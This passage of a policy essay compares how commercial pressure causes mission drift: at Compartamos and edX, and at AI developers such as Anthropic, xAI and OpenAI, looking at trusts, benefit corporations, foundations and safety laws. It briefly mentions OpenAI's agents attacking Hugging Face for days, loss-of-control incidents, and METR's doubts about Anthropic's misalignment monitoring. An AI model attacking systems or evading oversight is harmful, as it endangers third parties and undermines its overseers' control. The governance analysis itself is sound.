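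The share sale was a great success for the owners. Lewis (2008) reports that they had invested $6 million in total and sold about 30 percent of their shares for $450 million, which valued the whole bank at more than $1.5 billion. CGAP put their return at roughly 100 percent a year for eight years. In other words, the investment doubled eight times:

$6 million × 2⁸ ≈ $1.54 billion

Much of this money came from the borrowers. At the end of 2005, Compartamos charged about 86 percent interest a year before tax. Someone who owed $400 for a full year at that rate would pay $344 in interest. NextBillion's *Compartamos* reports that rates could exceed 100 percent and that the bank's annual return on equity had averaged 53 percent over seven years.

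Defenders answer that the profits paid for growth. Compartamos had 616,000 borrowers by the end of 2006, about ten times as many as when it became a company, and many of them might otherwise have gone to a worse lender. This is a serious argument, because low interest rates don't help people who can't get a loan. But the bank could have charged less and still grown, though more slowly. The share sale is harder to defend this way, because the $450 million went to the existing owners and not into new loans.

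Bodies with a public mission owned about two-thirds of Compartamos while it charged these rates, so ordinary investors were not mainly responsible. Just before the sale, the nonprofit that had started the bank held 39 percent of the shares, a fund run by the US charity Accion held 18 percent, and the World Bank's private-sector arm held nearly 11 percent. These owners could spend their gains on other good works, which gave them a respectable reason to accept high prices. Directors and managers, who held another 24 percent, worth about $355 million at the sale price, stood to profit personally.

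*Microfinance Mission Drift?* (Mersland and Strøm, 2010) tested whether microfinance as a whole had drifted from its mission, using 11 years of data on lenders in many countries rather than the example of one famous bank. The main measure was average loan size, since poorer people usually borrow less. The study also checked whether lenders were moving towards cities, towards individual rather than group loans, or away from women.

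They found no rise in average loan size across the industry, and no shift towards individual loans or city customers. That counts against the claim that commercial pressure made microfinance as a whole abandon the poor. But when a lender's average profit or average cost rose, its loans tended to get larger. The result for costs suggests that some apparent mission drift comes from inefficiency, because a lender with high overheads can't afford tiny loans.

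Compartamos could easily pass a test based on loan size. It had $316 million on loan to 765,000 clients, or about $413 each, in group loans that went mostly to women. But loan size measures whom a lender serves, not what it charges them, so a study of loan sizes can't detect a lender that drifts from its mission by charging more. Critics of Compartamos mostly objected to how much it charged.

### The sale of edX

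MIT and Harvard set up edX in 2012 as a nonprofit that would put university courses online for anyone to take. They gave it $80 million in total. In June 2021 they agreed to sell it for $800 million to 2U, a listed company that ran online degrees for universities.

Some of edX's drift came before its sale. From December 2018, only paying students in new courses could submit graded assignments, and free students lost access to each course when it ended. Campus Technology's *MOOC Operator EdX Solidifies Paywall* (2019) cites a judgement that this paywall was higher than that of Coursera, a for-profit competitor. The need for income had therefore changed edX while it was still a charity, as the theory of drift would predict, so a change of legal form can't have been the cause.

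MIT said edX was sold because it lacked the money to compete with companies spending heavily on technology and marketing. According to MIT News' *FAQs on agreement to sell edX to 2U, Inc. and fund nonprofit*, the universities could not recover their $80 million, because proceeds from selling a charity must go to a similar purpose. They got back $30 million in recent loans. The rest stayed with the original nonprofit, which they renamed Axim Collaborative and continued to govern.

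2U promised that for five years it would keep a free track for every course, protect learners' data, let universities stay on their existing terms and help improve Open edX, the free software behind edX. It also promised to hold edX in a public benefit company. *Close of the edX/2U transaction* (Schmidt, 2021) reports that the sale closed on 16 November 2021, after the Massachusetts attorney general and the state's highest court approved it.

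2U's *Membership Interest Purchase Agreement* (2021) provides much better ways to check these promises than the licences that Memorial Sloan Kettering and Crisis Text Line signed. 2U had to send the nonprofit a report every year, publish a version of it, and report its own material breaches. Its chief executive had to answer the nonprofit's questions in person once a year. The nonprofit could eventually ask a court to order 2U to keep a promise.

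Resolving a complaint would have taken time, though. 2U had 45 days to respond. The dispute then went to a joint committee, next to 2U's chief executive and the nonprofit's board, and finally to a mediator. Reaching the mediator could take about three months. If the nonprofit knew of a breach and failed to complain within six months, it lost the claim.

The promise of a free track shows how hard such a term is to check. 2U's *Our Mission Commitments* (2023) reported that "most of these courses" were free or low-cost, which is less than a free track for every course. In September 2026, with the five years still running, Whittle's *How to audit a course on edX* told learners on edX's own website that not every course had a free track. This may not be a breach. The published contract omits the schedule with the exact promises, and the courses without a free track include, according to edX's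 *What is the audit track*, boot camps and executive courses, which 2U also sells under the edX name. But if it was a breach, the six-month period probably began with the 2023 report.

2U had borrowed heavily to buy edX, and demand for its services was falling. It filed for bankruptcy in July 2024 with a plan to cut its debt by more than half, to about $459 million, Higher Ed Dive reported. The case took 51 days. A group of lenders received a significant stake in the company in exchange for their notes, according to Weil, a law firm involved in the case.

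Bankruptcy threatened the promises because a company reorganising under US law can often ask the court to let it drop a contract, leaving the other side with a claim for damages. 2U seems to have kept edX running much as before. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises 2U in Its Emergence From Bankruptcy* (2024) describes "complete continuity of its operations", and most edX courses still have a free track. But the promises now depended on lenders who had become owners, and who had wanted their loans repaid rather than a charity's business. 2U also became a private company, and New America's *2U’s Bankruptcy Signals Urgent Need for Federal Action* warned that this would cut off important public information about the company.

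2U bought edX largely to find students for its own expensive programmes more cheaply. Class Central's *Harvard and MIT’s $800 Million Mistake* (2024) reports that 2U spent about $3,900 to recruit each student and hoped to save 10 percent by advertising to edX's users. By 2024, most programmes on edX's home page came from 2U. A company can steer visitors away from free courses even while keeping thousands of them available.

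The charity's money was safe throughout because 2U had paid in cash. Axim held $735 million in mid-2023, which Class Central says is more than edX ever spent as a nonprofit. Class Central thinks Axim had achieved little with the money. The Tech (2024), MIT's student newspaper, counted 15 partnerships that Axim had funded with colleges and other institutions. Régis Behmo, who sits on Open edX's technical oversight committee, replied to Class Central that Axim was also putting substantial time and money into the software, and that the project was better focused now that edX no longer set its direction.

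The five years ended on 16 November 2026, so 2U can now drop the free track without breaking the agreement. It still owes the nonprofit one last report, due by mid-January 2027.

### What carries over to AI research

The Blue Cross case is the most useful to a regulator. Mendoza got $3.2 billion because he had the power to refuse the conversion and could point to a market price. An attorney general reviewing an AI nonprofit may have the same power, but would have no share price to point to when valuing a dataset or a research team.

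edX's choice of cash also spared Axim the OpenAI Foundation's problem of having nearly all its wealth in one company. The disadvantage is that MIT and Harvard gave up any role in governing edX and had only a contract to rely on. For online courses, that was probably a fair trade. For a developer of advanced AI, most of the public's interest is in how the company behaves, and a large endowment would be poor compensation for an accident.

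Enforcement under the edX contract was also slow, though fast enough for a course catalogue. If 2U wrongly removed a free course, the nonprofit could spend three months disputing the removal and then get the course back. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for two and a half days, and a safety condition that begins with a 45-day response period would do very little in a case like that.

The effects of turning commercial are harder to study in AI than in hospitals. Hospital researchers had data on hundreds of conversions, thousands of comparison hospitals and an outcome that about a quarter of patients experienced within a year, and they still disagreed. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, and the accidents that people fear most may be rare.

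Suppose that turning commercial doubles a lab's risk of a catastrophic accident from 1 percent to 2 percent a year, and that we watch five such labs for ten years. The chance of seeing no accident at all is:

- 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61 percent if commercial pressure makes no difference
- 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36 percent if it doubles the risk

So a perfect record over 50 lab-years would be little help in determining which was true. Some safety promises can be tested only once. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first will have no practical effect until such a project exists, and by then it will be too late to learn from a breach and write a better promise.

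Researchers can still track smaller changes. In the hospitals, pay fell in the year of conversion, before deaths rose, and an outsider with access to the accounts could have noticed. The equivalent figures at an AI lab would be the number of people who test models, the computing power they get, the time between finishing a model and releasing it, and the number of training runs that somebody monitors. None of these measures safety directly. A company can cut testing staff because its tools have improved, for example. Lab-wide incident counts would also help if companies had to report every incident. If California's allegations against OpenAI are right, a researcher using the company's public disclosures would have missed about two-thirds of its loss-of-control incidents.

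## How well do benefit corporations, trusts and foundation owners protect a safety commitment?

A safety commitment is a promise to limit, test or halt AI development or release because of risk. It is usually a policy that a company wrote and can rewrite. Some AI developers have tried to make such promises harder to drop by changing who controls the company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC) with a trust that chooses most of its directors. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, belongs to a charity. Ai2, EleutherAI and LawZero have kept their research inside a nonprofit.

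To judge these structures, it helps to ask who can replace the directors, who can sue them, how easy it is to remove the rule that protects the mission, and whether the mission's guardian has its own information and money. A guardian that hears about a dangerous model only from the people who want to release it is unlikely to overrule them.

| | Ordinary PBC | Anthropic's trust | Foundation owner | Independent nonprofit |
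|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who replaces directors | Shareholders | The trust, for four seats of seven | The foundation, if it has most of the votes | Usually the board itself |
| Who can sue | Shareholders with a large enough stake | The same shareholders | Shareholders; a regulator can act against the foundation | The attorney general |
| How to remove the rule | A board proposal and a majority vote | With the trust's consent, or by an override | Depends on the foundation's deed | Hard for the legal purpose, easy for a safety policy |
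| Guardian's information and money | No separate guardian | Notice of some major actions; no income from its share | Dividends, and whatever the company tells it | Full information; money from donors |

### What Delaware requires of a PBC

Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware. A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) must name its public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* makes the directors' duty to balance that benefit with other interests easy to meet. A director meets it by making an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment" would have approved the decision.

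The law allows the board of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to put safety first but doesn't require it to. Suppose a safety team warns that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. The directors read the warning, discuss how much revenue they would lose by waiting, and release the model. A court would probably find that they had done their duty. It would also protect directors who waited and lost the revenue. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* likewise explains that the PBC form permits directors to weigh the public's interests but does not make them accountable to the public.

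The people a model might harm cannot sue under the balancing duty, because directors do not owe it to them. Only shareholders can, alone or as a group, and only if they own enough of the company. For a company worth $500 billion, the thresholds are:

- Private: 2% × $500 billion = $10 billion
- Listed: $2 million, or 0.0004% of the company

Listing therefore greatly lowers the value of the stake a shareholder needs to qualify. At Anthropic's last private valuation of $965 billion, a shareholder would have needed about $19 billion. The company completed its stock market listing on 20 November 2026 at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), so about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at that price, would now qualify.

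A shareholder who qualifies to sue would find it much harder to win. The standard for directors is lenient, and the code also provides that a failure to balance is not bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate says otherwise. This lets a company shield its directors from paying damages, so a court order might be the most a shareholder could get. Shareholders also have little information, since a PBC must report to them on its public benefit only once every two years. It doesn't have to report to anyone else.

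### How xAI stopped being a benefit corporation

Delaware created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013 and at first required a two-thirds vote to give up the status. It removed that requirement in 2020 to make the form more attractive. A company can now drop its PBC status the same way it changes any other provision in its certificate. The board proposes the change, and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it. A founder with 51 percent of the votes and a friendly board can do this without any other shareholder's support. Under the old rule, that founder would also have needed about a third of the remaining votes.

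A company can restore the higher threshold by writing it into its certificate of incorporation, or it can give someone else a veto, as OpenAI did with its nonprofit.

Outsiders may get little notice when a company gives up its benefit corporation status. Elon Musk founded xAI in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. CNBC reported in August 2025 that state records showed xAI had ended this status by 9 May 2024. xAI had not announced the change, and one of Musk's lawyers still described it as a benefit corporation in a court filing a year later. Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission less than three months before xAI ended its benefit corporation status.

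This is a single case, from a state with different law, and nobody has shown that xAI became less careful as a result. It may have treated safety the same way before and after, in which case the benefit status was not protecting much.

### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 because it thought public benefit corporation status was not enough. The trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. It owns one special share, called Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. The number of directors it can elect grew in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to fill four of the seven seats, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

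Shareholders elect the other three directors in a general vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, a company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of that vote. All the ordinary shares together carry the other 49.9 percent, so public investors cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Issuing more shares does not change this split. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that if most of the remaining founders cannot agree on how to vote, their votes generally follow those of the public shareholders.

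Amazon and Google own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of Anthropic but cannot vote on general matters. Their shares are called Class N, the same name OpenAI uses for the shares that give its nonprofit control. Amazon and Google could apparently still sue Anthropic's directors, because the 2 percent rule counts all outstanding shares.

On the first test, Anthropic is well protected from outside investors. It is also well protected against losing its PBC status, since the board has to propose the change and the trust can choose most of the board. If the board did propose it, the founders could block it in the shareholder vote.

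A trust with the right to appoint most of a company's directors can still lose its majority by leaving a seat empty. Jay Kreps, one of the directors chosen by Anthropic's trust, resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the rules at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. The trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted management for about five months, though the trust could have restored its majority at any time by filling the seat.

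The trustees choose their own successors for renewable one-year terms. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, whose members include Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The committee cannot veto their choices, but the notice gives Amodei a chance to comment on the people who will help oversee her. A listed company normally needs independent directors on its nominating committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board.

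### How somebody could overrule the trust

Anthropic designed the trust as an experiment and wanted a way to undo it. In 2023 the company said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but Anthropic didn't publish the figures.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that without those figures, outsiders could not tell whether investors were able to abolish the trust at will. Anthropic had partly addressed this concern by saying that Amazon's and Google's shares would not count. The 2026 filing reduces the concern further, because investors now have little voting power. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees have a special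 class of shares, Class E, which vote only on certain limited matters.

The danger therefore now comes from insiders rather than investors. That may be an improvement, because Anthropic's founders say they left OpenAI over its direction, and Anthropic's staff may care more about safety than the average shareholder does. But insiders own much of the company. At OpenAI in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and that threat defeated the board. Requiring employees' votes for an override protects the trust only if employees disagree with the founders.

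As of early October 2026, the trust agreement was not public, nor was a related voting agreement that might have restricted how the trust chose directors. On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. The prospectus explained the trust's powers much more fully, but this disclosure came late for a body meant to represent humanity's interests.

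It is also unclear who would hold the trustees to account. The trust is a "purpose trust", which serves an aim and has no beneficiaries who could go to court. A charity's trustees at least answer to an attorney general. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, says that the company, or shareholders with a large enough stake held for long enough, could enforce it. The company is therefore one of the few parties that can sue the trust that supervises it.

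### What the trust knows and what it can stop

Anthropic must tell the trust before certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Their share pays no dividends, so they gain nothing from a release, unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, whose wealth depends on the company's value. But the share also gives them no income to hire their own experts.

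Expertise in AI risk has been a weak point of Anthropic's trust. Two of the five original trustees had a strong background in it: Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, and Paul Christiano, who is now on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Both had left by spring 2024, and Anthropic had not replaced them by the end of May. In October 2026 the trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

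Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot halt a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can. If the trustees thought a model was dangerous, they could advise against releasing it or replace directors, but replacing directors would be a slow way to stop an imminent launch. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen nothing in the prospectus that explicitly required management to defer to the board on such a decision. The board does have a safety and risk committee of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

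Whoever decides will also face large bills. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, which roughly equals that year's bills. The $117 billion it raised by listing would pay for a pause of some months, but the bills would remain under any voting arrangement. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

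### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's main safety commitment is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under the original policy, Anthropic would pause training if a model's abilities outpaced the promised safeguards. The policy was never part of the certificate of incorporation, and the board could change it after consulting the trust. The governance arrangements described above therefore protected the people who made that decision, but not the commitment.

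Anthropic had already loosened a detail of the policy in May 2025. The policy required security strong enough to stop most thieves from stealing a dangerous model's weights. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model to need this protection, Anthropic changed the standard to exclude threats from sophisticated insiders, meaning skilled employees or people who had recruited them. The change may have been reasonable, since such people are extremely hard to stop, but making it days before the company had to meet the standard made the standard look negotiable.

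The larger change came in February 2026 with version 3 of the policy, which dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. TIME reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promises to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of them reviewed by outside experts.

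Anthropic gave several reasons:

- Stopping would not help if less careful competitors carried on. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, made this argument to TIME.
- Tests of dangerous abilities often gave ambiguous results, so it was hard to tell whether a model had crossed a line.
- A single company could not meet the strictest security requirements without government help.
- Governments had not adopted the rules that Anthropic had hoped its policy would encourage.

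The argument about competitors is the most important and has considerable merit. If Anthropic stopped and others did not, the leading models would come from companies that it considers less careful, and it would lose the money and influence it uses for safety research. But this was also true in 2023, when it made the promise. A promise to pause has an effect only when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, usually because competitors will keep going. Anthropic kept the promise while it required little sacrifice and gave it up as the sacrifice grew, which is what the theory of mission drift predicts.

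The replacement also has a logical weakness. If three companies are close together and each promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead, none of them has to delay, however dangerous the models are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had warned that judging risk relative to competitors could allow the whole industry to lower its standards.

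Anthropic has kept to this position since. According to Mowshowitz, its October 2026 filing shows that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company on its own initiative, but would adopt other measures to slow frontier development only if the whole industry did.

The trust did not prevent the change, although it had chosen about half of the sitting directors. The trustees may have agreed with Anthropic's reasons or objected in private, and neither they nor the company has published their advice. The structure allowed a company to withdraw its best-known safety promise, but we cannot tell whether it failed. Anthropic is the only large AI developer with such a trust, so there is no other case to compare.

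### METR's review

The new risk reports allowed a more informative test. Anthropic reported that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, published a review of that claim on 20 October 2026.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to the safeguards and training that Anthropic controls. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

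If risk is low because models are limited, it will rise as they improve, and METR doubts that Anthropic would notice. This should worry anyone who relies on the new policy. The old policy was meant for this situation. It required stronger safeguards for more capable models, and a pause if those safeguards were late.

But Anthropic also deserves credit for the review. It gave a critic unpublished material, and the public learned something unflattering that neither the PBC's duty to report nor the trust had revealed. In Bovens's terms, METR could ask questions and pass judgement, but the only consequence it could impose was embarrassment. The trustees, who can replace directors, have not said what they thought of the review.

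### Mozilla and the company that pays for Firefox

A foundation that owns a company has much more direct power than Anthropic's trust. The Mozilla Foundation, a California charity, owns all of the Mozilla Corporation, which develops Firefox, so no outside shareholder can vote, sue or demand dividends. Yet Mozilla's case suggests that ownership alone is not enough to protect a mission.

Its weakness is income. Google pays Mozilla to be the default search engine in Firefox. In May 2025, Mozilla's finance chief, Eric Muhlheim, testified that Firefox brought in about 90 percent of the corporation's revenue and that about 85 percent of this came from Google. Google therefore supplied about three-quarters of the total:

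0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 77 percent

Muhlheim was testifying because a judge had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through payments like these, and the US government wanted to ban them. Mozilla, a charity that campaigns for an open and competitive web, opposed the ban, even though this meant defending a monopolist's payments to itself. Its argument was respectable, since Firefox is one of the few browsers that does not depend on an engine from Google or Apple, and it might disappear without the payments. In September 2025 the judge let the payments continue but prohibited exclusive deals.

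Mozilla also withdrew a promise in February 2025, when it removed from its website a statement that it had never sold its users' personal data and never would. Mozilla explained that some laws define "selling" so broadly that they cover ordinary arrangements with advertising partners, and said it still did not sell data in the usual sense. Like Crisis Text Line with its "never ever ever", Mozilla gave up an absolute promise while seeking revenue, although it had no investors asking it to make more.

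This is one company, and its promises concern privacy rather than dangerous technology. But a supplier or customer can also become more important to an AI lab than its owner. Anthropic could not train its models without its largest computing suppliers, even though they have no votes.

### The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaces a board

Foundations control many Danish companies, including Carlsberg. The largest is Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Through a holding company, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28 percent of Novo Nordisk's shares but 77 percent of the votes, because some shares carry more votes than others.

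In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation used its control of Novo Nordisk to push for a new board. The company had lost its lead in obesity drugs to Eli Lilly, and its share price had fallen by more than half. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board quickly, while the directors preferred a slower change. On 21 October the chair and six other independent directors announced that they would leave. Shareholders elected the foundation's candidates on 14 November. The foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, became chair of the company.

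The Novo Nordisk case shows that a foundation can remove a board quickly, which critics doubt OpenAI's nonprofit would do. But the Novo Nordisk Foundation acted because the company was losing ground to a competitor. The foundation pays for its grants partly from Novo Nordisk's dividends, so higher company profits also served its mission. The case is therefore little evidence of whether a foundation would dismiss directors for selling too much. It also left one person leading both boards, the kind of overlap that critics dislike at OpenAI.

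A public body, the Danish Business Authority, supervises Danish foundations that own companies, which gives them one advantage over Anthropic's trustees. Foundations rarely own companies in the United States because of tax law. A private foundation and its insiders generally cannot hold more than 20 percent of a business together, with a narrow exception for foundations that own all of it and give away the profits. Mozilla's and OpenAI's nonprofits avoid the limit because neither is a private foundation.

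### Evidence from Danish foundations

Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, and his colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less than other companies, change their managers less often, and perform about as well. An often-cited Danish estimate is that about 60 percent of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10 percent of other companies.

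The gap is probably much smaller than it looks, because founders do not give away companies at random. They usually do so late in life, when the company has already succeeded. Suppose that of every 100 new companies, 20 are still alive after 20 years, 16 after 40 and 12 after 60. Suppose also that founders give foundations only companies that are 20 years old, and that foundations make no difference at all. Over the next 40 years, the two groups would compare as follows:

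- Foundation-owned companies: 12 ÷ 20 = 60 percent survive
- All companies, counted from their founding: 16 ÷ 100 = 16 percent survive

A study can control for much of this by comparing companies of the same age, size and industry. The founder's character is harder to control for. Someone who gives a company to a foundation may also have hired patient managers and avoided debt, and those habits could explain why the company lasted. Lasting longer is also not always good, since a foundation can protect a badly run company from a takeover that would improve it.

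Thomsen and Henry Hansmann found that companies owned by Danish foundations tended to perform better when the foundation's board kept its distance from the company's board, for example by sharing fewer members with it. This is a correlation, and the measure was financial, but it gives some support to those who want more directors at OpenAI to serve only on the nonprofit's board. None of this research measures whether foundation-owned companies keep promises about safety, and no foundation-owned AI developer has a long enough record to study.

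### Three labs that stayed nonprofit

A nonprofit can avoid the problem of controlling a commercial company by operating without one. Ai2, EleutherAI and LawZero have all tried this, with very different budgets.

| | Ai2 | EleutherAI | LawZero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mainly one foundation, which now pays for individual projects; in 2025, $152 million from Nvidia and the US National Science Foundation for open models | Grants and sponsors; annual budget under $3 million in early 2025 | About $30 million from donors at its launch in June 2025 |
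| Work | Trains and fully documents its own OLMo models | Released one of the largest open language models of early 2022; now mostly research | Designing an AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals |
| Loss of staff | At least ten people to Microsoft by May 2026 | A co-founder, Connor Leahy, left to start the company Conjecture in 2022 | Too new to judge |

AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero as a nonprofit to protect it from commercial pressure. He said that its first donations would last about 18 months. LawZero has no shareholders, but it still has to raise money, and a lab that has to return to its donors every year or two has some reason to work on what they like.

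As far as anyone knows, these labs have kept their commitments, but they have seldom had to give up much to do so. None has a model that would earn the lab billions of dollars if it ignored a safety warning. Their structure protects a safety policy mostly by keeping them small enough that following the policy rarely requires a sacrifice. If one of them discovered how to build a far more capable model, it would face the same need for money that led OpenAI to change its structure in 2019.

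An organization may also keep its promises but lose the ability to carry out its mission. When Ai2's researchers left for Microsoft, the charity kept its purpose, board and policy of openness, but lost much of its ability to do the work. A certificate of incorporation can't prevent that loss. Ai2 could offer researchers unusual freedom to publish, which some value enough to accept a lower salary, but it couldn't match a large company's computing power.

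### Does outside law matter more?

Critics of this approach say that the public should not have to care who elects Anthropic's directors, just as it relies on a regulator's inspections to judge a nuclear plant, not on the plant's shareholder agreement. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compares six ways of governing AI against standards that include Bovens's definition of accountability. He rates accountability as strong for the US Food and Drug Administration's control of AI medical devices, because the agency can demand evidence and withdraw approval. He describes AI labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six designs, but also the one that governs the most capable systems. He notes that the ratings are one person's judgement.

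California and the EU now have safety laws for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. They can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give regulators a safety framework that meets set criteria. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

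The fines differ enormously. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes. At that rate, three percent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion.

These laws have advantages over internal structures. They apply to a company whatever its legal form, so xAI could not escape SB 53 by ceasing to be a benefit corporation. A public official with no shares in the company enforces them. Founders and employees cannot vote to repeal them, though they can lobby against them. If all developers must follow the same rule, Anthropic's objection to pausing alone is much weaker.

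But SB 53 mostly holds companies to safety frameworks they write themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, the median was 18 percent, and Cohere came last with 8 percent. Many frameworks said only that a company "may consider" pausing, a commitment that is difficult to violate, and did not make clear who had the final decision. A company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the industry would have scored 54 percent, so the companies could have avoided much of the shortfall.

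Under SB 53, a developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps the document it wrote for SB 53 separate from its older voluntary policy. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the law had been in force for less than two months and did not prevent the change. The EU's code is more demanding because regulators set the criteria rather than the company, but they have been able to impose fines for only four months.

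Internal structure still matters for the decisions these laws leave to the company, such as how strong a framework to write and whether to delay a model that meets it. It can also affect what a regulator finds out, because a regulator usually needs someone inside the company to notice a problem first, and a director who does not depend on the chief executive for a seat has less reason to hide one. In turn, a trustee or nonprofit director who wants to slow a release is in a much stronger position if going ahead would break the law.
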